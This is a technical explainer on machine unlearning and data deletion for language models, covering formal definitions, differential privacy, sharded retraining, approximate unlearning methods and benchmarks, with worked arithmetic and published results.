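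Training starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Comparing one model with one reference would therefore not show whether the model has forgotten the data. Instead, the definitions compare how likely each procedure is to produce each possible model.

### Exact unlearning

Call the training procedure A, the full training data D and the forget set F. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model A(D), the data and F, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

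P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] = P[A(D∖F) ∈ T]

T can be any set of models, such as those that would complete a sentence with the user's phone number. Because the two probabilities always match, someone who inspects the new model cannot work out whether the user's chats were in the original training data, however much computing power they have. In this respect exact unlearning is stronger than key destruction, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

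Retraining on the retain set satisfies the definition directly. A few kinds of model can satisfy it without retraining. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels a new item by looking up the most similar stored examples, so the provider only has to delete one entry. This doesn't work for a language model, which doesn't store its training examples as separate entries.

The definition covers only the new model, so the provider must still delete every copy of the old weights.

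### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow the two probabilities to differ by a limited amount. Their definition requires that, for every set T of models,

P[unlearned model in T] ≤ e^ε · P[retrained model in T] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.5 the ratio is at most e^0.5, about 1.65. If 2% of retrained models would have some property, at most 3.3% of unlearned models would have it, plus δ.

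The same limit applies to an observer who tries to guess from the model whether the user's chats were in the training data. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely. If δ is zero, the best possible guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 62% for ε = 0.5, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.3% for ε = 5. In the cipher game described earlier, 62% would be an advantage of 0.12, whereas a secure cipher leaves an attacker with a negligible advantage. Certified removal can therefore leave a much larger trace than destroying a key. But its limit holds against any amount of computing power, so it doesn't weaken as computers improve.

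Guo and colleagues show that it is not enough for the unlearned weights to be numerically close to the retrained ones. A model could have one weight for each training example, which moves away from zero only if that example was in the data. If an unlearning procedure shrinks one of these weights from 3 to 0.001, the model is almost identical to the retrained reference, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the example was in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add randomness during training, so that the reference's weights also vary and hide small remainders. They call certified removal a very strong requirement and accept that weaker ones may satisfy many people who ask for deletion.

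### Deletion across the whole service

A provider could unlearn the user's chats exactly and still hold traces of her elsewhere. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) therefore compares two versions of the entire service. In the real version, the user sends data to the company and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal version, she never contacts the company. The service is deletion-compliant if the company's whole memory and everything that anyone else has seen are nearly the same in both versions. The match can be perfect, statistical (so close that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the versions apart) or computational (so close that no realistic computer could).

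This definition covers traces of deleted data that the other definitions miss. If a system stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal its size and perhaps its owner. History-independent data structures avoid this because their layout depends only on what they currently hold. The definition also requires the company to remove information it derived from her data, including any effect on a model. Garg and colleagues note that this goes beyond the GDPR, which they read as requiring deletion only of the data itself.

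The hardest demand to meet concerns what other people have learned from the model. If the old model gave her phone number to a stranger last year, the stranger has seen something that would not exist in the ideal version, and no later change to the model can undo that. Even if the model then unlearned her data exactly, the service would not be deletion-compliant.

Key destruction also falls short of the strict definition, because the user's ciphertext remains in the backups after the provider destroys her key, and in the ideal version there would be no ciphertext. Garg and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which a company may remember that it deleted something as long as it cannot tell what. Key destruction can meet the computational form of that variant, because without the key, a chat encrypted with a secure cipher cannot feasibly be distinguished from any other of the same length.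 Like the other definitions, deletion compliance assumes an honest company.

Several researchers consider the strict definition unworkable for services that exist to show people's data to others, such as public message boards, which could never satisfy it. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and secrecy are separate goals and offer a weaker definition, which history-independent storage can meet. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, reply that for some services a system could meet this weaker definition without deleting anything meaningful. Their proposal, deletion-as-control, lets a company use the data freely until it receives a deletion request. After that, the company's internal state must be one that could plausibly have arisen from its dealings with everyone else.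 If Bob copied Alice's posts onto the board before she requested deletion, his copies may stay because Bob sent them.

Deletion-as-control is closer to what people expect when they delete stored data. Someone who removes a post expects the website to stop using it, but doesn't expect the website to erase it from readers' memories.

### Deletion in advance

A provider can also arrange training so that no single record has much effect on the model. Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind. For any training data D and any record x in it,

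P[A(D) in T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖x) in T] + δ

and again the same with the two swapped. This is the condition for certified removal, except that the unlearning procedure has disappeared. The model that the provider already has is as close to the retrained reference as the definition requires. When the user asks for deletion, the provider erases her stored chat and leaves the model alone.

The usual method changes gradient descent in two ways. The software calculates the gradient of each text separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length C, so that no text can push the weights further than that. It then adds random noise to the total before taking the step:

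g = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ clip(∇Lᵢ, C) + noise of size σC ]

Here B is the number of texts in the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise relative to the largest contribution one text can make to the update. The noise hides whether any particular text was used. It does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it, and the model can still learn patterns that many texts share. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and ε is the total used over the whole run.

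Guo and colleagues point out that differential privacy is sufficient for certified removal but not necessary. A nearest-neighbour classifier can forget an example perfectly, yet it isn't differentially private because it stores its training examples. They place removal methods between retraining, which takes a lot of computation at each request but loses little accuracy, and differential privacy, which takes no computation at each request but makes the model worse for everyone.

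The two approaches also differ when many people ask for deletion. If all one million users did, exact unlearning would leave the provider with a model trained on no chats, while a provider that had used differential privacy could keep its model unchanged. Garg and colleagues accept this only if the deleted data is not too large a share of the total, whereas under deletion-as-control Cohen and colleagues allow the provider to ignore every request. The provider can truthfully tell each user that the model barely depends on her, even though it depends heavily on all the users together. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the right to deletion belongs only to each person separately or also to a group.

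### Ten records instead of one

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, and a person usually has many. Suppose the provider guarantees ε = 0.5 for each chat, and the user has ten. Taking her chats out one by one can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^0.5 each time, so removing all ten can change it by

(e^0.5)¹⁰ = e⁵ ≈ 148

ε has grown from 0.5 to 5. A result with a 0.1% chance in a model trained without her could have a 15% chance in the model trained with her. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of up to about 230. These are worst-case limits, and ten ordinary chats would probably have much less effect, but the provider can't guarantee that.

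The remedy is to treat everything from one user as a single record, which researchers call user-level privacy. The software then limits the combined influence of all her chats on the model. To do so, it has to identify which chats are hers, so the training snapshot must keep some link to her account.

How much protection a given ε provides also depends on how easy the secret is to guess. With ε = 2, training on a person's record can make an output up to 7.4 times as likely. A model that never saw the user's ten-digit phone number might produce it by chance about once in ten billion attempts, and a model trained on one record containing it could do so about once in a billion. But if a model without her data would answer "yes" 10% of the time when asked whether she has a particular illness, the model with her data could answer "yes" up to 74% of the time. The same guarantee therefore protects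 the phone number very well and the diagnosis rather poorly. When European regulators judge whether a model is anonymous, they similarly consider how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of it.

### Language models trained this way

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model released in September 2025, appears to be the most capable language model publicly trained from scratch with differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used it as its privately trained model. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps, each using roughly 518,000 sequences of text.

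The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 760 words. The software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may hold part of one person's text or texts by several people. Some documents also appeared in the training mixture more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, ε becomes 14 and the limit on the ratio is about 1.2 million, which is no protection in practice.

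*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that Google chose this unit because the training data came from mixed sources with no clear owners. It recommends user-level privacy where the data maps to users, as in a chat service.

Privacy cost the model a good deal of quality. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019:

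| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at about five years of progress. The loss is greatest on trivia, as expected from a method that suppresses information that only a few texts contain.

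Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also made models state more falsehoods. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the real ones. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the articles were written after its training ended. The noise added during private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so a private model often makes something up when it has not learned a fact.

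A chat provider would more likely take an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on users' chats. Google has done this with models of several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for private training. The guarantee then covers the chats but not the data used to train the original model. That is enough for the user's deletion request, unless the original model also learned about her from the web.

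Ramesh and colleagues tested how much private fine-tuning can teach a model. They used about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products released after the original model's training data ended. On those products, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. In a smaller test on GPT-2 with invented facts, the private models with ε of 13 or less learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2, but it trained on 13 trillion tokens with very large batches, so the outcome depends heavily on scale. A service with a million users would do better than these experiments, though probably still worse than one that trained without privacy.

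In return for the loss of quality, the model memorises less. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorisation, although the same test had detected some in every earlier Gemma model. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that most such samples occur only once in the training data, and text that appears once is the least likely to be memorised anyway. They tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy.

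This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because five copies count as five records and raise ε to 10. Diwan and colleagues also could not check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data. But the result matters to anyone whose details appear on several web pages, since a guarantee for one record gives them little protection.

### Removing a record and removing a fact

All these definitions concern the effect of particular records, but a person who asks for deletion may care more about whether the model can still produce a fact about her. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally produce one that appears in many. Learning these repeated facts makes the model useful, but it also means that removing one person's records may not stop the model from producing information about her.

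Suppose the user's sister has mentioned the diagnosis in a chat of her own. The provider deletes the user's chats and retrains the model from scratch, which is the strongest remedy under any definition of forgetting. Retraining removes all influence of the user's records, but the sister's chat is still in the retain set, so the new model may have learned the diagnosis from it.

A provider can't always find the other records that reveal a fact. Garg and colleagues give the example of a service that calculates a secret pseudonym from each user's name. A user opens an account under her real name, then a second one using her pseudonym as the name, and later deletes only the first. The service still holds information about her real name, because it can work backwards from the pseudonym. But it has no indication that the two accounts are connected. Under their definition, the service is responsible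 for the remaining information only if she asks it to delete both accounts.

A model can also state a fact without having been trained on the record that contains it. Before any fine-tuning, 52% of the claims that Ramesh and colleagues' original model made about the science topics were correct, even though the articles were newer than its training data. The model had presumably seen the same ideas elsewhere. Similarly, a model that had never seen the user's chats might correctly infer her illness from a description of her medicines. The retrained reference would do the same, so the inference would count as harmless under every definition here. Preventing it would require removing the model's general knowledge of medicine.

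Stored data has the first of these problems in a milder form. Deleting the user's chats from a database also leaves her sister's chats in place, but the provider can search the remaining text for the user's name. A database doesn't have the second problem, because it returns only what somebody put into it.

If the provider wants the fact itself gone, it could also delete the sister's chat, against her wishes, or train the model to withhold the fact. Withholding makes the model less similar to the retrained reference. If a model talks freely about everyone in a family except one person, a user can infer that somebody probably asked for her removal. Removing a fact can therefore conflict with the formal definitions of forgetting.

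The user may at least want to know whether an answer about her came from her own chats. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, treats this as a problem of quickly predicting, after some extra computation during training, how the model would have behaved without chosen data. An artist could use such a method to learn whether a model would still have produced a particular picture without their work. According to Gunn, no existing method can do this to any desired accuracy for real AI systems. Gunn proposes one that can, provided that the model's behaviour changes smoothly enough as its training data changes, but has tested this assumption only in a few experiments on a very small model. The computing and storage required rise with the inverse square of the error, so cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much of both. Even a perfect method of this kind would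 only measure how much the user's chats had influenced an answer, and would leave the weights unchanged.

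## Retraining without the deleted data

The most direct way to remove the user's influence from the weights is to delete her chats from the training data and train again. This produces the retrained reference, so nobody has to judge whether the model is close enough to it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full retraining is widely considered the method that best complies with the GDPR. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, describes the cost of full retraining as very high.

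A rough estimate gives an idea of the cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 13 trillion tokens, as many as VaultGemma did, therefore needs

6 × 70 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Retraining would take 3.8 million hours on a data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At an assumed $2 per hour, that would cost $7.6 million, excluding staff, failed runs and testing. The largest models cost many times more.

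The chat provider needs far less computing because it used the chats only for fine-tuning. It can repeat the fine-tuning from the base model. If the million users wrote 10,000 tokens each, one pass over their chats takes about 2,900 chip hours, or $5,800. Repeating it every month would cost about $70,000 a year, and testing each new model might well cost more than the computing. Full retraining is therefore hardest to afford for data used to train the base model, such as a blog that a developer copied from the web.

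### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to repeat only part of the training. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the training data at random into S shards, with each record in exactly one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them.
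3. It divides each shard into R slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, continues on the first two slices and saves another, and so on until the training covers the whole shard.
4. To answer a question, it asks all S models and takes a majority vote, or averages the probabilities they assign.
5. When a user asks for deletion, it finds the shard and slice that hold her record, removes the record, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice and repeats the training from there.

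The other models were never trained on the record, and the repeated training leaves it out. The result is exact unlearning, provided that deletion requests do not depend on how the data was divided.

With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Slicing reduces this further, but by a third at most. The average share of a shard's training that the provider must repeat is

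2/3 + 1/(3R)

Deleting one record means redoing, on average, more than half of the training on its shard, because the later steps cover more data and take more computation than the early ones. With 50 slices the share is about 67%, so with 20 shards a single request takes 3.4% of the work of full retraining.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A given shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes K of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards to retrain is therefore

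S · [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards. Handling requests one at a time doesn't avoid this, because 20 separate requests take as much time as one full retraining.

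By the same arithmetic, if the software scattered one user's ten chats at random, her deletion request would affect about eight shards. To avoid this, the provider has to keep each user's chats in one shard, which again requires a link between the training data and the user's account.

The amount of retraining depends heavily on how often people ask for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google figures of roughly one request per million records. Those figures cover right-to-be-forgotten requests for search results, and a chat service would probably see a far higher rate, since anyone who closes an account may want their data deleted. If the provider can predict who will ask, it can put those people's data in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries, one of which had much higher deletion rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule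 and colleagues warn that such grouping could make a model less fair, because the people it treats badly may be the most likely to leave.

### What smaller shards cost

Each model in the ensemble learns from less data, and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With more than 20 shards, it fell by over five points even on simple tasks like these.

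ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining for 39 requests, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses dropped by 19 points. With 20 shards, each model trains on about 64 photographs per category. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes helped somewhat. Starting from a shared model already trained on other data helped much more. With ten shards, it reduced the accuracy loss on a different image set to about four points for the top guess and less than one for the top five.

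In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2025) later tested SISA by removing a random 5% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The removal affected the earliest slices of all five shards, and SISA took 530 seconds, against 417 for full retraining. Its accuracy also fell from 87% to 69%. Removing 5% of the data should not lower accuracy that much, and full retraining lost less than half a percentage point, so the drop may be due more to how the team repeated the training than to SISA.

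SISA suits large language models poorly because a provider that splits the data into 20 shards has to run 20 models to produce every reply. Storing the checkpoints costs less. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 checkpoints, which would take up 140 terabytes for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. That much storage costs about $3,200 a month at one of the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote.

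Combining the replies is also awkward. A majority vote works when the models choose from a fixed list of labels, but two chat models can give the same correct answer in different words. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) faced this problem when it applied SISA to models that generate data. It pooled samples from each model, which doesn't work for a single chat reply. The provider could average the models' probabilities for each next token, but if a fact appears in only one shard, only one model in 20 would have trained on it, and the other 19 would usually outweigh that model.

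The results with a shared starting model suggest sharding only the fine-tuning, which leads towards training a separate part of the model for each source. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) still describes unlearning methods in general as not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

### Requests that depend on the model

SISA's guarantee assumes that people request deletion without regard to what the model does. In practice, the model's behavior may prompt their requests, which researchers then call adaptive. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who show that a public model exposes members of a minority group, after which people in that group ask for deletion.

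*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show how adaptive deletion requests break the guarantee. A data set with two copies of every record is split at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the answer for records in its shard and a blank for all others. The ensemble is right when two of the three models return the answer, which happens for the roughly two thirds of records whose copies are in different shards.

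Now suppose that exactly the people whose records the ensemble gets right ask for deletion. Every remaining pair sits together in one shard, so only one model was trained on each pair and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would shuffle the data again and get about two thirds right. The two procedures produce visibly different models, although SISA removed every deleted record as promised. SISA's result still contains information about who left, because their choices depended on the original shuffle and SISA never redraws it.

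Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three image datasets, with every shard's model public. They guessed each training image's shard by finding the model most confident of the correct label, since neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they have trained on. They then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. After a full retraining with a fresh shuffle, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time. With SISA, the rate was clearly different from half.

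Their remedy has several parts. The provider draws each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or none. It shows users only the ensemble's answers, with enough randomness added to hide how it divided the data. This is differential privacy applied to the shuffle instead of to the records. Each answer uses some of a fixed privacy budget, and when the budget runs out the provider retrains everything with a new shuffle. The number of answers it can give before then is

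ε² / (8 ε₁² ln(1/δ))

where ε is the total budget, ε₁ is the amount each answer uses and δ is the usual small allowance. With ε = 0.5, ε₁ = 0.001 and δ of one in a million, the budget lasts for about 2,260 answers. A chat model makes one prediction per token, so that is a handful of replies. Hiding each vote that well also takes noise worth roughly a thousand votes, which would swamp an ensemble of 20 models.

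Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. Modest noise during training defeated their own attack with a small loss of accuracy, but other attacks might still succeed. Gupta and colleagues also ask companies that offer deletion guarantees to publish the parameters.

Full retraining with a new shuffle avoids the problem, but people still need a chance to react to the new model. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that lets the public try a model and request deletion before it publishes the weights. One person, Bob, finds that the model does not reproduce his personal information, so he does not request deletion. After the company removes other people's data, the final model does reproduce Bob's information, but it is too late for him to request deletion before publication. They also show that people who coordinate their requests,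 such as a guild of authors, can in theory change a model's performance more than people who act separately.

Releasing a new model after every deletion request creates a different risk, even when the unlearning is exact. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that an attacker who can query the model before and after may recover the deleted data by comparing the answers. If only one user's data is removed between two versions, any systematic difference between the versions comes from her chats. Handling requests in large batches hides her data among other people's and takes less computation per person, but she has to wait longer for deletion.

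### Starting again from protected data

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose to keep a model that the provider can safely return to. Their method, EUPG (efficient unlearning with privacy guarantees), has four steps:

1. The provider makes a protected copy of the training data, by adding noise or by shuffling details among similar records.
2. It trains a base model on the protected copy.
3. It fine-tunes that model briefly on the original data to recover accuracy, and puts the result into service.
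4. When a user asks for deletion, it discards the model in service, goes back to the base model and repeats the fine-tuning without her data.

A person's original records affect the new model only through the protected copy. This is weaker than exact unlearning, because a limited trace remains. In one version, the software groups at least 30 similar records and shuffles their details within the group, so an attempt to match a person to her record succeeds at most one time in 30. Another version applies differential privacy to the data itself, with ε = 1.

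On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images deleted, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy after deletion | Time for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 94.3% | 417 seconds |
| SISA, 5 shards | 69.2% | 530 seconds |
| EUPG, groups of 30 | 85.4% | 24 seconds |
| EUPG, ε = 1 | 83.2% | 24 seconds |

On three tables of personal data, neural networks using EUPG matched full retraining. Across all four data sets, EUPG was on average nearly 15 times as fast as full retraining. Its preparation takes longer than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 it would make up the extra time by about the second deletion request. With ten times as much fine-tuning, accuracy on the images reached 92.6%, but deletion then took more than half as long as full retraining.

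The image result at ε = 1 is weaker than it looks because the guarantee covers only images that differ in up to 16 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024. For a whole image, ε could be as high as 64, which is no protection. The base model's accuracy was also only about 20% before fine-tuning, compared with 10% for guessing, so nearly all of its final accuracy came from the original images.

EUPG has not yet been extended to language models, and free text is harder to protect than a table, because an illness can appear anywhere in a chat. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues suggest protecting only the small share of training data that is not public. In Help Net Security's *Machine unlearning gets a practical privacy upgrade*, Domingo-Ferrer adds that anonymising a growing data set is notoriously difficult. The chat provider's base model never saw the chats, which is better than training it on a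 protected version of them. EUPG would help mainly where personal data has to go into the base model.

### Predicting the retrained model's answers

Gunn's method, which estimates how a model would behave without chosen data, could help a provider before it retrains. It gives each training record i a number wᵢ, which is 0 if training uses the record normally and 1 if training ignores it. One step of training becomes

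θ_new = θ_old − (1 − wᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θ_old)

The model's answer to a question, such as the probability it assigns to the user's phone number, is then a function of these numbers. The provider knows the answer when all the numbers are 0 and wants to know it when the user's are 1. A Taylor series can estimate that answer from how quickly it changes as the numbers move away from 0, how quickly that rate changes, and so on.

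Storing all those rates is impossible, since a million records have a trillion second-order rates. Instead, the software repeats the training several hundred times, each time tracking what would happen if all the numbers changed slightly in a random combination. To make a prediction, it weights each run by how strongly its combination involved the user's records, then combines the results so that the effects of everyone else's records largely cancel.

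Gunn tried this on microgpt, a tiny model that learns to generate names. Gunn removed the 18 names containing the letter x and used 500 runs to predict how well the model would then handle the name "max". A straight-line estimate was not accurate enough, but adding the higher-order terms fixed this. For the chat provider, 500 runs of the fine-tuning would cost at least $2.9 million, and each prediction would need at least 500 times the computation of an ordinary answer. The provider could check a few sensitive prompts this way, but could not run the service on predictions. Gunn also cautions that such predictions do not fully solve unlearning and that careless use can harm privacy.

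### Which checkpoints to destroy

Each of these methods leaves old files that still carry the user's influence:

| Method | The provider must destroy | It may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The old model and every checkpoint saved after training reached her chats | The base model and earlier checkpoints |
| SISA | In her shard, all checkpoints from her slice onwards, including the final model | Earlier checkpoints in her shard and everything from the other shards |
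| EUPG | The model in service and all checkpoints from fine-tuning on the original data | The base model trained on the protected copy |
| Gunn's predictions | The stored results of every run | Nothing computed from her chats |

If her chats were in slice 30 of 50, under SISA the provider would have to destroy 21 of its 1,000 checkpoints. Besides the weights, a checkpoint usually contains running averages of recent gradients, which the software needs to resume training. These averages also carry traces of the data, so the provider has to delete the whole file.

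A provider that keeps updating one model in small steps would have to rebuild every version starting with the first one trained on a user's deleted chats, because each version builds on the one before. Other companies may also have built on the model, and according to Grasshoff and colleagues, companies in such a chain typically know only the ones directly before and after them.

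## Changing a trained model so that it forgets

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights until the model resembles the retrained reference, usually in a few passes over the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation this takes as negligible next to retraining. For simple models, the result can come with a mathematical certificate. Algorithms with proofs exist for more complex models, but Lee and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for modern language models, so a provider has to rely on tests.

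### A certificate for simple models

Guo and colleagues, who defined certified removal, also built a method that achieves it for linear classifiers. Such a model has one weight per input feature, and training finds the single set of weights w* with the lowest loss. At that point the total slope of the loss is zero, so the slope from one person's record exactly cancels the slope from everyone else's. Once her record is gone, the remaining loss slopes by −Δ at w*, where Δ is what her record contributed. The new lowest point is nearby, and the method estimates it in one step:

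w_new = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope changes as each weight moves. If the loss is a perfect parabola, this step, known as a Newton step, lands exactly on the retrained weights. For other convex losses (those with a single valley) it misses slightly and leaves a small slope, the residual. With n records, the residual is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here C limits the slope one record can contribute, γ limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. More data means a smaller error.

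To hide the residual, Guo and colleagues add a random tilt of size σ to the loss during the original training. The certificate holds while the residuals from all removals so far add up to less than

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

When the total exceeds this budget, the provider has to retrain. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. With ε = 1, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual records use up the budget fastest. Among handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones had the largest effect on the weights, so the data of a person with a rare illness would probably be harder to remove than a typical user's.

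One step is less accurate when a model has about as many weights as records. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when both numbers grow a hundredfold, the error shrinks only tenfold after one step but a thousandfold after two.

The certificate does not carry over to deep networks, whose loss has many valleys. Training usually stops before it reaches the bottom of one, so the slopes do not cancel, and leaving out a record may lead training into a different valley. The Hessian is also far too large, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights, it would take up 4.5 exabytes at two bytes per entry. Guo and colleagues avoid these problems by training the deep part of a network on public data and only the final, linear layer on data that people may ask to delete.

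### Running training backwards

For language models, the simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, L_F:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L_F(θ_old)

If the probability of the next digit of the user's phone number falls from 3% to one in a million, the loss on that digit rises from 3.5 to 13.8, and the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that training a model to raise its loss on a text keeps changing the weights at a steady rate even after the model has forgotten the text. The model soon produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

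The usual remedy is to train on some of the retain set at the same time. The combined loss is

L = −L_F + α L_R

where L_R is the loss on the retain set and α sets its weight. Another version penalises the model for changing its predictions on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on the ascent itself. If p is the probability that the current model gives to a passage and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the method minimises the average of

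(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

over the forget set. Each step is then a gradient ascent step multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The multiplier starts at 1 and approaches zero as the passage becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to 0.18 once p is ten billion times smaller than p₀. In a 50-token passage, a drop that large only requires each token's probability to fall to 63% of its original value on average. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

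These methods need the forget set, and NPO also needs the original model to calculate p₀. A chat provider would therefore have to keep the user's chats and the old weights until the unlearning run finished.

### Changing activations and adding adapters

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer hands to the next are its activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), one of the methods that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested, scrambles them for the unwanted material. It minimises

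‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

where h is the activation in a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c is a size. Text from the forget set, x_F, now produces noise in the middle of the model, while text from the retain set, x_R, produces almost the same activations as before.

A provider can also leave the original weights W₀ alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights:

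W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices of width r, and α is now a scaling factor. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, under 1% of the layer's 16.8 million. In *ALTER*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) use one shared A, a separate B for each topic to be forgotten, and another B for what the model should keep. They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and computer security. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 24.4% on the biology questions, about the rate for guessing, and from 62.1% to 57.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

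An adapter of this kind adds weights meant to make the model forget, but it deletes nothing from the original weights, W₀. Anyone who has both can recover the original model by removing the adapter. The provider can instead merge the adapter into W₀ and destroy the original. This doesn't work for ALTER, which has to keep W₀ because it chooses among its adapters while the model runs.

### What TOFU and MUSE measured

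Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped most later research. For one of them, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned models on all the pairs. The task is to make a model forget two, ten or twenty of these authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

TOFU scores a model on two measures. Model utility combines nine results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality compares the model with the retrained reference. For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. It then tests whether these ratios are distributed differently in the two models. The score is the test's p-value, which is the chance of seeing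 a difference at least that large if the two models behaved alike. A score above 0.05 counts as a pass.

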